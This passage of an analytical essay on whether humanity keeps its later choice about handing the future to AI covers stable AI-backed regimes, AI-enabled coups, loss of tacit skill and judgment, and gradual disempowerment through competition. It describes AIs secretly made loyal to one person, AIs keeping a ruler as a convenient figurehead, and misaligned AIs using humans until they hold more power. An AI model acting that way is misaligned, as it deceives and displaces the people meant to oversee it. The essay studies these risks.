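The remaining threats to such a regime are disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 for the risk of a natural existential catastrophe this century, and AIs could survive many disasters that would starve humans. The regime could guard against enemies at home by assigning an AI to watch each person around the clock. In 2022, computing power that probably matched a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later it might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year to watch one person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would have to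 go this far. It would mainly have to keep others from building a rival force or escaping into space.

The table shows how these measures would deal with what ended earlier regimes.

| What ended regimes in the past | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government, or one power that nobody can challenge |
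| Aging and death | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao | AIs that don't age, and perhaps medicine that stops human aging |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | A lead too big for any invention to overturn, and eventually an end to major inventions |
| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AIs in place of soldiers, officials and workers |

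Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they know of no convincing objection but can't show that they have found every source of change. They are most confident that a regime could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since one that accepts complete stagnation would avoid most of what could change its values. To last trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth and perhaps deal with aliens. Leaving aliens out of consideration, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long.

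They address what is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it. They don't claim it would be possible as soon as AGI exists, and they allow that very few people may want to build an institution they could not later change. But they don't think stability would necessarily take much effort. Once major inventions have stopped, people no longer die of old age and AIs can serve any goal equally well, values might settle without anyone planning it.

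### How a small group could get there

A regime could begin with a coup in one country, without an agreement among the world's great powers. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people, or even one, could seize a country with AIs that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

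Today even dictators need people to fight for them, run their offices and go to work, and those people can refuse. If AIs loyal to one person do this work instead, strikes and disobedience lose most of their force. The head of an AI company could also have each generation of AIs build a hidden loyalty into the next, and governments could eventually buy these AIs for their armies. If one project were far ahead, its leaders might have sole use of millions of AI strategists and hackers.

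Davidson and his coauthors illustrate this with the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves, who runs the US government's central AI project. He replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him and has them make all later systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt those systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Reeves would not need to control all the armed forces, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

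Davidson and his coauthors suggest that anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first seize the country that leads in AI. William MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive if AIs rapidly speed up AI research. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he put the chance of such an "intelligence explosion" starting within ten years at over one in three.

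In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how short-term power could become permanent. If the leaders of a world government can probably hold on to power for ten years, they could use that time to develop ways to hold on for another twenty, and use those twenty to find ways to add forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders could start extending their control for respectable reasons, because fast technological progress might put biological weapons within many people's reach, and widespread surveillance would reduce the danger.

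Death would no longer limit a dictator's rule. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime could also design its future subjects, including most AIs and perhaps human children. MacAskill thinks these subjects would probably approve of the regime because it had designed them to, so it would hardly need to watch them. A democracy could make a similar mistake by designing its children to share its norms. This could end moral progress if such progress depends on new generations growing up without too much pressure to agree with older ones.

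### What such a regime could do with the choice

A regime like this could ban machine minds forever, use AI only as a tool of government, or hand power to an AI it chooses.

A permanent ban would prevent succession, but the regime would have trouble making it permanent. The argument that such a regime could last a million years relies mostly on AGI. A government that destroyed all its advanced AIs would again depend on human soldiers and human heirs, with whatever help it could get from genetics and medicine, and would face most of the difficulties Caplan describes. To make the ban last, it would probably have to keep the machines and deny that they had minds, much as an exclusion law does on paper. If the ruler could repeal the ban, the ruler would still have the choice, but if AIs enforced it even against the ruler, no human would.

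A ruler whose power rests on AI has more to gain by using it as a tool, which makes this the most likely of the three. It could also be cruel. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that if AIs deserve moral consideration, a state could deny them protection and make them suffer for national goals. The technical problems of a later handover might be fairly well solved, because the regime would know how to make AIs do what it wants. But those AIs would be built to obey, and a good successor probably needs other qualities. The ruler could hand over at any time but would have little reason to. MacAskill thinks many of the central cases of lock-in are like this, with people in power who could change course but won't. Aguirre's claim that humanity *can* hand over later would then be true only of the ruler, who probably wouldn't do it.

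A handover to the ruler's chosen AI may be plausible, because aging dictators struggle to find reliable heirs. A human heir might turn out to be a reformer like Gorbachev, while an AI trained on the dictator's opinions could keep them for as long as it ran. AI succession would then happen under human control and by human choice, but not the choice Aguirre had in mind, because one person would be choosing an AI for its loyalty.

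A ruler who cannot be removed could still choose well. MacAskill grants that a dictator might reflect at length or give up power, and one who faced no elections or commercial rivals could take decades to decide whether to hand the future to AI. Someone who cares only about whether the future ends up in good hands needs to know how likely the ruler is to judge well. MacAskill is pessimistic because he thinks world dictators are more likely than most people to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and would never have to listen to an opposing view. For someone who thinks humanity as a whole should decide, the choice is lost once nobody can remove the ruler, even if the ruler is wise.

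### When human rule depends on AIs

A ruler who gives AIs control of the army and the police has already made a trust handoff, because the AIs could take over if they tried. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo mentions enforcement as a reason to hand off trust. For example, the United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever. Neither could trust human leaders to keep the promise, but both might trust suitably trained AIs. A dictator who wants to bind future generations has a similar problem and could also use AIs to enforce his wishes.

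Human rule meant to be permanent may therefore last only as long as the AIs allow it. A coup leader would depend on the AIs from the start. As a commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out, most humans would oppose the coup, so the leader could not easily use humans to keep the AIs in check. In another scenario from the same discussion, the leader believes they are in charge, but the AIs are only keeping them in place for a time because a human leader is convenient in international politics. Outsiders, and perhaps the leader, could not easily tell this from a human dictatorship.

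Whether the ruler has also handed off decisions depends on whether they can still change the AIs' orders. If they can, a human is in control, but the regime can change whenever the ruler has a change of heart or is manipulated into one. If the ruler has instead bound the AIs to a constitution that no human can alter, the regime is more durable, but humans have less control over it. The AIs now make the important decisions, guided by what a human once wanted, and that is already close to AI succession.

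The AIs might end such a regime themselves. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that misaligned AIs might know they were misaligned and be honest enough to give decisions back to humans. AIs that served a tyrant imperfectly might do the same, or they might keep power. In that case, humanity's successors would be AIs that it had not chosen and that a tyrant had built to be obedient.

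One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that if AIs seize a country for someone and then hand that person power, alignment is probably going well. Another replied that misaligned AIs might simply keep using the human until they had more power. If the first commenter is right, people are especially likely to know how to build trustworthy AIs in worlds where a dictator rules securely. They would have much of the technical ability needed for a good handover, but no say in whether it happens.

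### The case against very long stability

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in, the idea that a society could become permanent, as one of the two weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He agrees that technology could remove many causes of change, including death, new generations, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its people are doing. He is less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because even a government with complete control of its own people can be attacked by another.

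Karnofsky thinks this competition could end if being a few months ahead in AI amounted to being several centuries ahead in science, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. If competition continues, it may favor whoever is most aggressive and hardworking, and the outcome would be predictable even though no one chose it. People might also deliberately protect a world in which things can still change. Karnofsky is far from confident about any of this, and thinks most of his larger argument would hold even without lock-in.

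A reader of MacAskill's summary objected that if there are several undying institutions with conflicting values, natural selection may operate among them, and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. Competition also matters greatly in Caplan's estimates, since he puts the risk at 0.1% if the number of countries does not shrink. A contributor to *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* doubts that today's technology is enough, and thinks China's methods of controlling its Uighur population are not good enough to let it outcompete the free world. But the contributor worries that new technology could change that.

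Ending aging might also prolong dictatorships less than one might expect. Finnveden and colleagues report an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This doesn't quite contradict Caplan, who was writing about a few unusually secure tyrants, but it suggests that most rulers lose power for other reasons before aging would end their rule.

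Copying also provides limited protection. A majority vote among copies works when their errors are independent, but copies of one mind are likely to share blind spots. If the original AI misunderstands something that nobody thought to test, a thousand copies may agree on the mistake. The regime could avoid unfamiliar situations by stopping all change, but it would then be poorly prepared for any it could not avoid. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a regime would need, because one attack might do more damage in a centralized world than in a divided one.

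Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes MacAskill's claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious. The Republic of Venice, one of the longest-lived governments known, lasted about 1,100 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would have to keep its risk of collapse to about 1 in 1.4 million per year. Finnveden and colleagues argue that past instability is weak evidence, because AI could remove the causes. But they don't claim that their list of causes is complete, and it comes from governments that humans ran. Over a million years, a government run by AIs might fail in ways that nobody has seen yet.

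These objections cast doubt on a regime that lasts for millions of years, even if AI could make regimes last much longer than they do now. They are weaker against one that lasts for a thousand, as in Caplan's estimate. A society that escaped such a regime would still be at risk because, as Karnofsky observes, a society without lock-in can adopt it at any time, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it indefinite. The people who regained the choice might also be in no position to use it, since their ancestors would have lived under the regime for forty generations. If MacAskill is right about the design of new beings, the regime might have chosen what these people wanted before they were born.

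## Losing the skills and knowledge needed to hand over

Handing over later requires people who can build a good successor and people who can recognize one. A civilization that waits without AI mainly risks losing the ability to build. After a two-century ban on advanced AI, for example, it might have excellent philosophers but no working AI systems. If a civilization keeps using AI while it waits, the main risk is losing the ability to judge. AIs left to do its research might produce a new candidate every week, with no human able to assess it.

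### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Under a long prohibition, papers and code could survive in archives, but the people who had trained large AI systems would retire and die, and some of their knowledge would be lost. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. People learn it by working alongside someone who has it, so it can vanish if a generation has no chance to practice. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 paper, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, that if nobody designed or made nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit part of the craft might disappear. Anyone who wanted the weapons back would then have to reinvent them, even if they still had the old diagrams.

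Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. When it opened in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb and much of the nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a friend not to join because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff had grown to about 3,000. They had to learn how to mold high explosives without cracks or bubbles, how to shape plutonium, and how to detonate an explosive shell at every point almost simultaneously. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill turned out to be just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

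They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the fastest computers in the world, but said that even their best programs left out major pieces of physics, so they also relied on experienced judgment. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual yield came within 25% of it. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the craft into a classified textbook and failed. The interviewees estimated that in the late 1980s the United States had only fifty to seventy good designers.

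The spread of nuclear weapons also suggests that documents alone are not enough to pass on a skill. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed, because they had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. Britain and France later took about five years from the start of development to a first test, China about nine and India about ten. America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two test bombs, in 1953, fizzled.

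None of this is conclusive, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Some of the designers who stressed the importance of their judgment were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. Livermore failed partly because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Every foreign program's first test seems to have worked, which is surprising if the craft is so hard to learn. The slower countries may have had less money or uranium. The evidence also supports delay much more strongly than permanent loss, since several countries rebuilt the craft with little or no help from those who already had it.

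The American weapons laboratories have gone through a milder version of the same experiment since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. In Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* (2005), the head of the agency in charge of the weapons said that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* reports that the laboratories have trained a new generation using supercomputers and small underground experiments. Their managers still say that the weapons' reliability rests on expert judgment, and without a full test, nobody can be sure how good the newcomers' judgment is.

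The same weapons program also lost the ability to make a classified material called Fogbank. The program had kept few records, and most of the people who had made the material were gone. Engineers needed several years to make it again, and eventually worked out that the original had depended on an impurity its makers had not known about.

Training a large AI system probably takes similar judgment, although AI researchers work mostly with code, which people can copy exactly. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it, so the original development time is a rough guide to the delay. For modern AI, this might be the years since neural networks became good at recognizing images, around 2012, or at worst the seventy years or so since the first neural networks. A civilization that lifted a ban after two centuries might need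 a few decades to catch up, and could need longer if the people who imposed the ban had wanted the knowledge to disappear. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse.

A reinvented AI successor might also differ from the original. The Soviet team did not regard its bomb as entirely identical to the American one. Suppose people studied one kind of AI for decades before a ban and concluded that it would be a good successor. Their descendants might follow the same papers and build an AI that behaves differently, and the old evidence would then no longer be a safe guide to whether it would be a good successor.

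Storing the trained system itself would avoid most of this. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Archivists would have to recopy it from time to time, but that costs little. Unlike an old bomb, a stored model could also answer questions about how people used to build such systems, though people would need chips that could run it.

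### Rebuilding after a collapse

Chipmaking is much harder to preserve than files. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and it depends on many other firms for parts. A ban on advanced AI might leave most of the chip industry alone, since phones and cars need chips too, but a nuclear war or a very deadly pandemic might destroy it.

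Past disasters give mixed evidence about how much people forget. After Roman rule in Britain ended in the early fifth century, potters there stopped using the wheel for nearly three hundred years, although people across the Channel still had it. But the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century without any comparable loss of technology. The difference may be that Britain lost the towns, trade and army that had sustained demand for pots. Advanced chips would be especially vulnerable to that kind of loss, because making them requires an enormous market and a long chain of suppliers.

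In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. More than 80 million would survive, about as many as were alive three thousand years ago. They would have libraries, domesticated crops and many broken machines to take apart. One of his worries is that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal that powered the first industrial revolution, so a second might have to begin with charcoal and water power.

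Nobody has seen an industrial civilization recover from a global collapse, so any estimate is partly a guess. Recovery could also stop well short of advanced chips. If recovery took a thousand years, people could still choose to hand the future to AI afterward, but only if nothing else had permanently removed that option in the meantime.

### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Knowledge could also stop growing without any catastrophe. In *The End of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) considers what would happen if people kept having too few children to replace themselves. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and he cites averages of 1.8 in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy.

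In the simplest version of Jones's model, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people, and that number falls steadily:

(dA/dt) / A = αN, with N = N₀e^(−ηt)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, N is the population, α measures how good people are at finding ideas, and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. As the population shrinks, growth slows toward zero, and total future growth is finite. If knowledge and income per person are growing by 1% a year while the population falls by 1% a year, income per person eventually levels off at about 2.7 times its present level. If ideas also get harder to find, as Jones's preferred estimates suggest, it levels off at only 60 to 90% above its present level. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

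In this model people never forget anything, so a society that already knew how to build a good successor would still know how when few people were left. A society that had not yet learned how might never learn, because it may have only a limited number of discoveries left to make. If the population fell by 1% a year, today's eight billion people would become about 1.1 billion after two centuries, roughly the population of 1820, and about 50 million after five centuries.

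Jones also finds that society can wait too long to encourage larger families. He compares how many children families choose to have with how many would be best for everyone, counting the ideas that additional people would produce. Population and knowledge can grow forever if society acts early enough, but after a long delay there is so much knowledge per person that additional people add little to it, and even the best policy leads to an Empty Planet. With his numbers, it is too late once productivity growth has slowed to about 0.1% a year.

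He stresses that this is not a forecast. Groups with large families might come to dominate, as Hanson also expects, or people might stop dying of old age. AI might also produce enough ideas to keep growth going. A civilization that gave up advanced AI to keep its options open would lose an obvious remedy for a shortage of researchers.

Jones adds that if knowledge decays at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population will fall instead of leveling off. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Joseph Henrich suggests why knowledge might decay. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island's roughly 4,000 people had about two dozen kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Older Tasmanian sites contain bone tools and fish bones, but both disappear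 from the record by about 3,000 years ago.

Henrich supposes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but luck or experiment makes a few of them better, and the best becomes the model for the next round. A large group produces more of these lucky copies. The average skill then changes in each round by

Δz = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical copy falls short and b is how much copies vary. A skill lasts only if N is at least e^(a/b − 0.577). When a is seven times b, this means about 620 learners, and when it is eight times b, about 1,670. If a group of 4,000 learners shrank to 1,000, its members would go on getting better at the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

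The theory has drawn heavy criticism. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that the effect disappears if people learn only from their parents. Henrich had found that learning from parents would slow the change without altering the number of learners needed, but his result still requires some people to seek out the best person to learn from. Vaesen and colleagues also say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easier to make than the baskets and canoes they kept. Of eight studies that compared population size with other explanations for complex culture, such as environmental risk, only two found that size mattered. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, describe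 an experiment in which larger groups improved on earlier work no more than smaller ones did, though they do not conclude that size never helps.

Tasmania is therefore weak evidence about a world of a billion people who can read. Henrich's formula may be more relevant to small crafts within a large society, because N is the number of people learning a particular skill from one another. For American bomb design, N was a few dozen. A prohibition could bring the number of people who train AI systems close to zero even if the world's population stayed large. Even for these crafts, the thresholds don't apply literally, because specialists write things down and, as Vaesen and colleagues note, have more time to practice.

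### Losing the ability to judge

A civilization that keeps using AI avoids most of these losses because it goes on building new systems, even if AIs do more and more of the building. But its people may get worse at judging what the AIs produce. A commenter on an August 2026 post about civilizational handoff argued that human institutions can remain formally intact after people have lost the competence to take back control. The post had imagined humans staying busy after a handoff by answering the AIs' questions and reviewing their proposals. The commenter replied that reviewing gives people no practice in thinking up options, choosing under pressure and carrying out the choice. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves, and they tend to delegate the expensive decisions first, which are the ones that built their judgment. Their reviews may sound competent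 long after they have lost the ability to produce comparable work. If the AIs are doing well, nothing exposes the loss, and keeping humans in practice looks like a waste of money.

Medicine offers some evidence that relying on AI can have this effect. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Because of a trial already under way, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that doctors did without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations so that doctors could get used to the AI.

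The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The link with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study cannot show that AI caused the drop, because other things also changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result. The clinics with the largest drops had also started with the highest detection rates, so some of the decline may be chance. On average, doctors found almost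 the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which would presumably be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms missed more cancers when they expected AI to help. Such lapses in attention are quite different from a civilization forgetting how to think about its successors. But the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI, so if AI did cause the drop, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

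The researchers could measure the decline because laboratories can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI would be a good successor. People might get worse at judging this for a century and have no detection rate that would show it.

The commenter's claim is too strong as a general rule, since people often check work they could not have produced. A mathematician can follow a proof that took someone else ten years to find, and a computer can verify each step. The claim is more convincing where there is no independent check, as is the case for much of the decision about succession. Some parts are easier to judge, such as whether an AI told the truth about a past event or ran a company well, and people could keep judging those competently while losing the ability to judge the harder questions.

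Banning AI might not preserve this judgment either. People who had never dealt with an advanced AI would have to rely on old books to decide whether one was honest or conscious. Even if they reasoned well about ethics, they might be easy to fool.

### Which losses would last

Most ways of losing the ability to build a successor seem likely to delay a handover rather than prevent it. People rebuilding the technology would know that it is possible, which its inventors did not, and would probably have some of the old papers, code and models. The loss would be permanent only if something also kept people from trying again, such as gradual extinction, an industry that could not restart, or a ruler's ban.

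Lost judgment need not be permanent either. Every generation has to learn to judge from scratch, and people could go back to making hard decisions for themselves. But they would first have to notice that something was wrong, and the people best able to notice would be those who still had good judgment. The rest might ask the AIs, but that would help only if they could tell which AIs to believe.

In the earlier worked example, a civilization that cannot build a successor keeps the 0.5 that human control is worth. One that can build successors, but whose judgments of them are no more accurate than a coin toss, gets 0.45 if it acts on those judgments. If it instead trusts what the AIs say about themselves, and bad ones are as persuasive as good ones, it accepts whatever it is offered and gets 0.4.

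So lost judgment is the more serious loss, mainly because people may not notice it. They might then hand over to a bad successor before anyone found the mistake. If they knew they could no longer tell good successors from bad ones, they could refuse them all, keep the 0.5 and start training people again. A missing chip factory would at least delay the handover until someone rebuilt it.

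## Competition that hands over power without a decision

Humanity could also lose the later choice by handing over power gradually, without ever deciding to. A hospital lets an AI schedule operations, a bank lets one approve loans, a ministry lets one draft regulations, and an army lets one plan supply lines. Each has good local reasons, and none thinks it is deciding who should run civilization. But after enough such delegations, AIs would be making most of the important decisions, and succession would already have happened by the time people debated it.

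Competition could lead to AIs taking over without anyone having decided whether they should, or which ones should. Humanity would then have lost the choice, just as it would if a taboo or a dictator prevented succession.

### A game with two rivals

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to keep humans in charge of their main decisions or delegate those decisions to AI. Each starts with 3 points, which stand for everything its owners care about, including a say in how the business runs. A company that delegates becomes faster and cheaper to run, so it gains 1 point and its rival loses 2. Each pair of numbers gives A's result first, then B's.

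| | B keeps humans in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans in charge | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps humans in charge, A gets a payoff of 4 by delegating to AI and 3 by keeping humans in charge too. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping humans in charge. So A does better by delegating no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and get 2, though each would get 3 if both kept humans in charge. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and two countries deciding how far to automate their armies could face it too. Each player can hand over power this way without ever choosing AI succession, by letting AI run a little more each year.

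Real rivals meet again and again, which can help them. Suppose each company holds back for as long as the other does, and delegates for good once it sees that the other has. A cheat then gets 4 points a year until its rival notices and 2 a year afterward, instead of a steady 3. Let d be how much a company values next year's points compared with this year's, and L the number of years before the rival notices. Holding back pays if

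d^L ≥ 1/2

If the rival notices within a year, the company only has to value next year at least half as much as this one (d ≥ 0.5). If noticing takes three years, d has to be at least 0.79, and a chief executive who expects to be out of a job by then could easily value the future less than that. Detection is likely to be slow because outsiders can't easily see how much a company or an army lets its AIs decide. The bargain also fails if a short lead is enough to win outright, since the loser can't retaliate. Retaliating also means delegating to AI, so carrying out the threat brings about what both sides wanted to avoid.

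The leading AI companies may be in a game like this. In September 2026 OpenAI described how its agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the company's chief scientist was calling at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Its rival Anthropic also wants coordination, and says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its figures for automated research would shift if companies agreed on a pace. Such statements are cheap, and a company may simply want a slowdown that hurts its rivals more. But they are what one would expect from players who prefer 3 to 2 and can't get there alone. (In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits that each company could adopt on its own, and Kaplan (2026), in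 *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures.)

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a related argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well the variants spread, and AIs have all three. Hendrycks expected competition among companies and armies to favor AIs that take over human roles and promote their own spread, much as evolution favors selfish species. He thought this might end in human extinction.

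Competition can shift an industry to AI-run firms even if no cautious company ever changes its mind. If firms run entirely by AI start with 1% of an industry's sales, and each year their sales grow by 10% relative to everyone else's, they will have half the industry after 48 years. With a 50% advantage, it takes about 11 years.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is that people do much of the selecting. Breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves, and developers can discard AIs that lie or disobey. But buyers select only for what they can see and are willing to pay for. An AI that is very good at persuading customers to keep it would succeed even if keeping it was not good for them.

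### What human participation does now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) trace this kind of competition across society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They use the term to mean that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone or any sudden jump in AI ability.

They argue that institutions serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which limits how far they can neglect those people. The second reason is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has needed people.

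In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI could compete in nearly every job that involves thinking, including the ones displaced workers would move to.

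Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose to firms that don't. An AI can be copied in minutes, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves taxes and labor laws that have few equivalents for AI. And once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer train for it, so employers need AI more. Their paper illustrates a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A society that watched wages for signs of trouble might therefore see them rise for years.

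People could still end up rich, living on dividends or government payments while AIs make a growing share of economic decisions. In a worse outcome, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms.

For Kulveit, the Xhosa prophecy illustrated a limit on culture, which is that ideas need living humans to carry them. That limit weakens once AIs can write, recommend and read. As an example of an idea that suits machines, Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on data that included the coverage. An unrelated model from Meta would then start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, though the harm was small. Kulveit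 and colleagues also compare the possible future of human culture to the present situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence over the states they live in.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can listen less to their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed educated workers, and investing in them helped to bring about democracy two generations later. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AIs as police and clerks would resemble the oil states. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AIs which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is.

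Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let these three systems keep one another in check can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also shift the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs them. If it protects culture by regulating what AIs may say, it gains power over what its critics hear.

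The argument about oil states is probably the best supported, since there are real cases to examine. However, some states with oil, such as Norway, are firmly democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, which may be encouraging for countries that are democracies when AI arrives. The claims about culture have much less evidence behind them. Kulveit and colleagues give no overall probability, but they quote a 2024 estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth in a way that leads to human extinction.

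### Whether obedient AIs would prevent it

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on AIs that don't do what their owners want or leave some humans in power. He argues that people may stop earning wages, but some will still own capital, which AIs can invest for them. Governments can tax whatever AIs earn. As long as people have the money, AIs will make culture for human tastes, and few people will imitate those visibly harmed by addictive content.

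Davidson also finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose their power if they had truthful AIs to warn them. They are few enough to strike a deal, and they would play the game repeatedly. He guesses that everyone losing power after people have solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He would also leave much of the work on this problem for later, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond.

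Kulveit answered that alignment in the ordinary sense would not be enough. People could still lose their influence even if an AI did what its developer wanted and settled conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Property and taxes exist because states enforce them, so people who live on dividends need the state's goodwill more than people who can earn a wage. People can also keep formal power after they lose real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but in the thirteenth century the king had a real say in them and could spend the money.

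Kulveit then asked whom a government's AIs would obey. If they serve the state as an institution, officials will end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If they obey the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. Davidson wondered why the officials wouldn't see this coming and change the AIs' goals. Another reply in the same discussion was that leaders might accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AIs do as they please afterward. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who accepted.

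Some of the British monarchy's powers lapsed quietly, but the largest changes came under threat of violence. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne, so one reader thought the British example supported the opposite conclusion. The royal veto is one of the powers that lapsed quietly. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708. No law has abolished the veto, but hardly anyone in Britain expects a monarch to use it.

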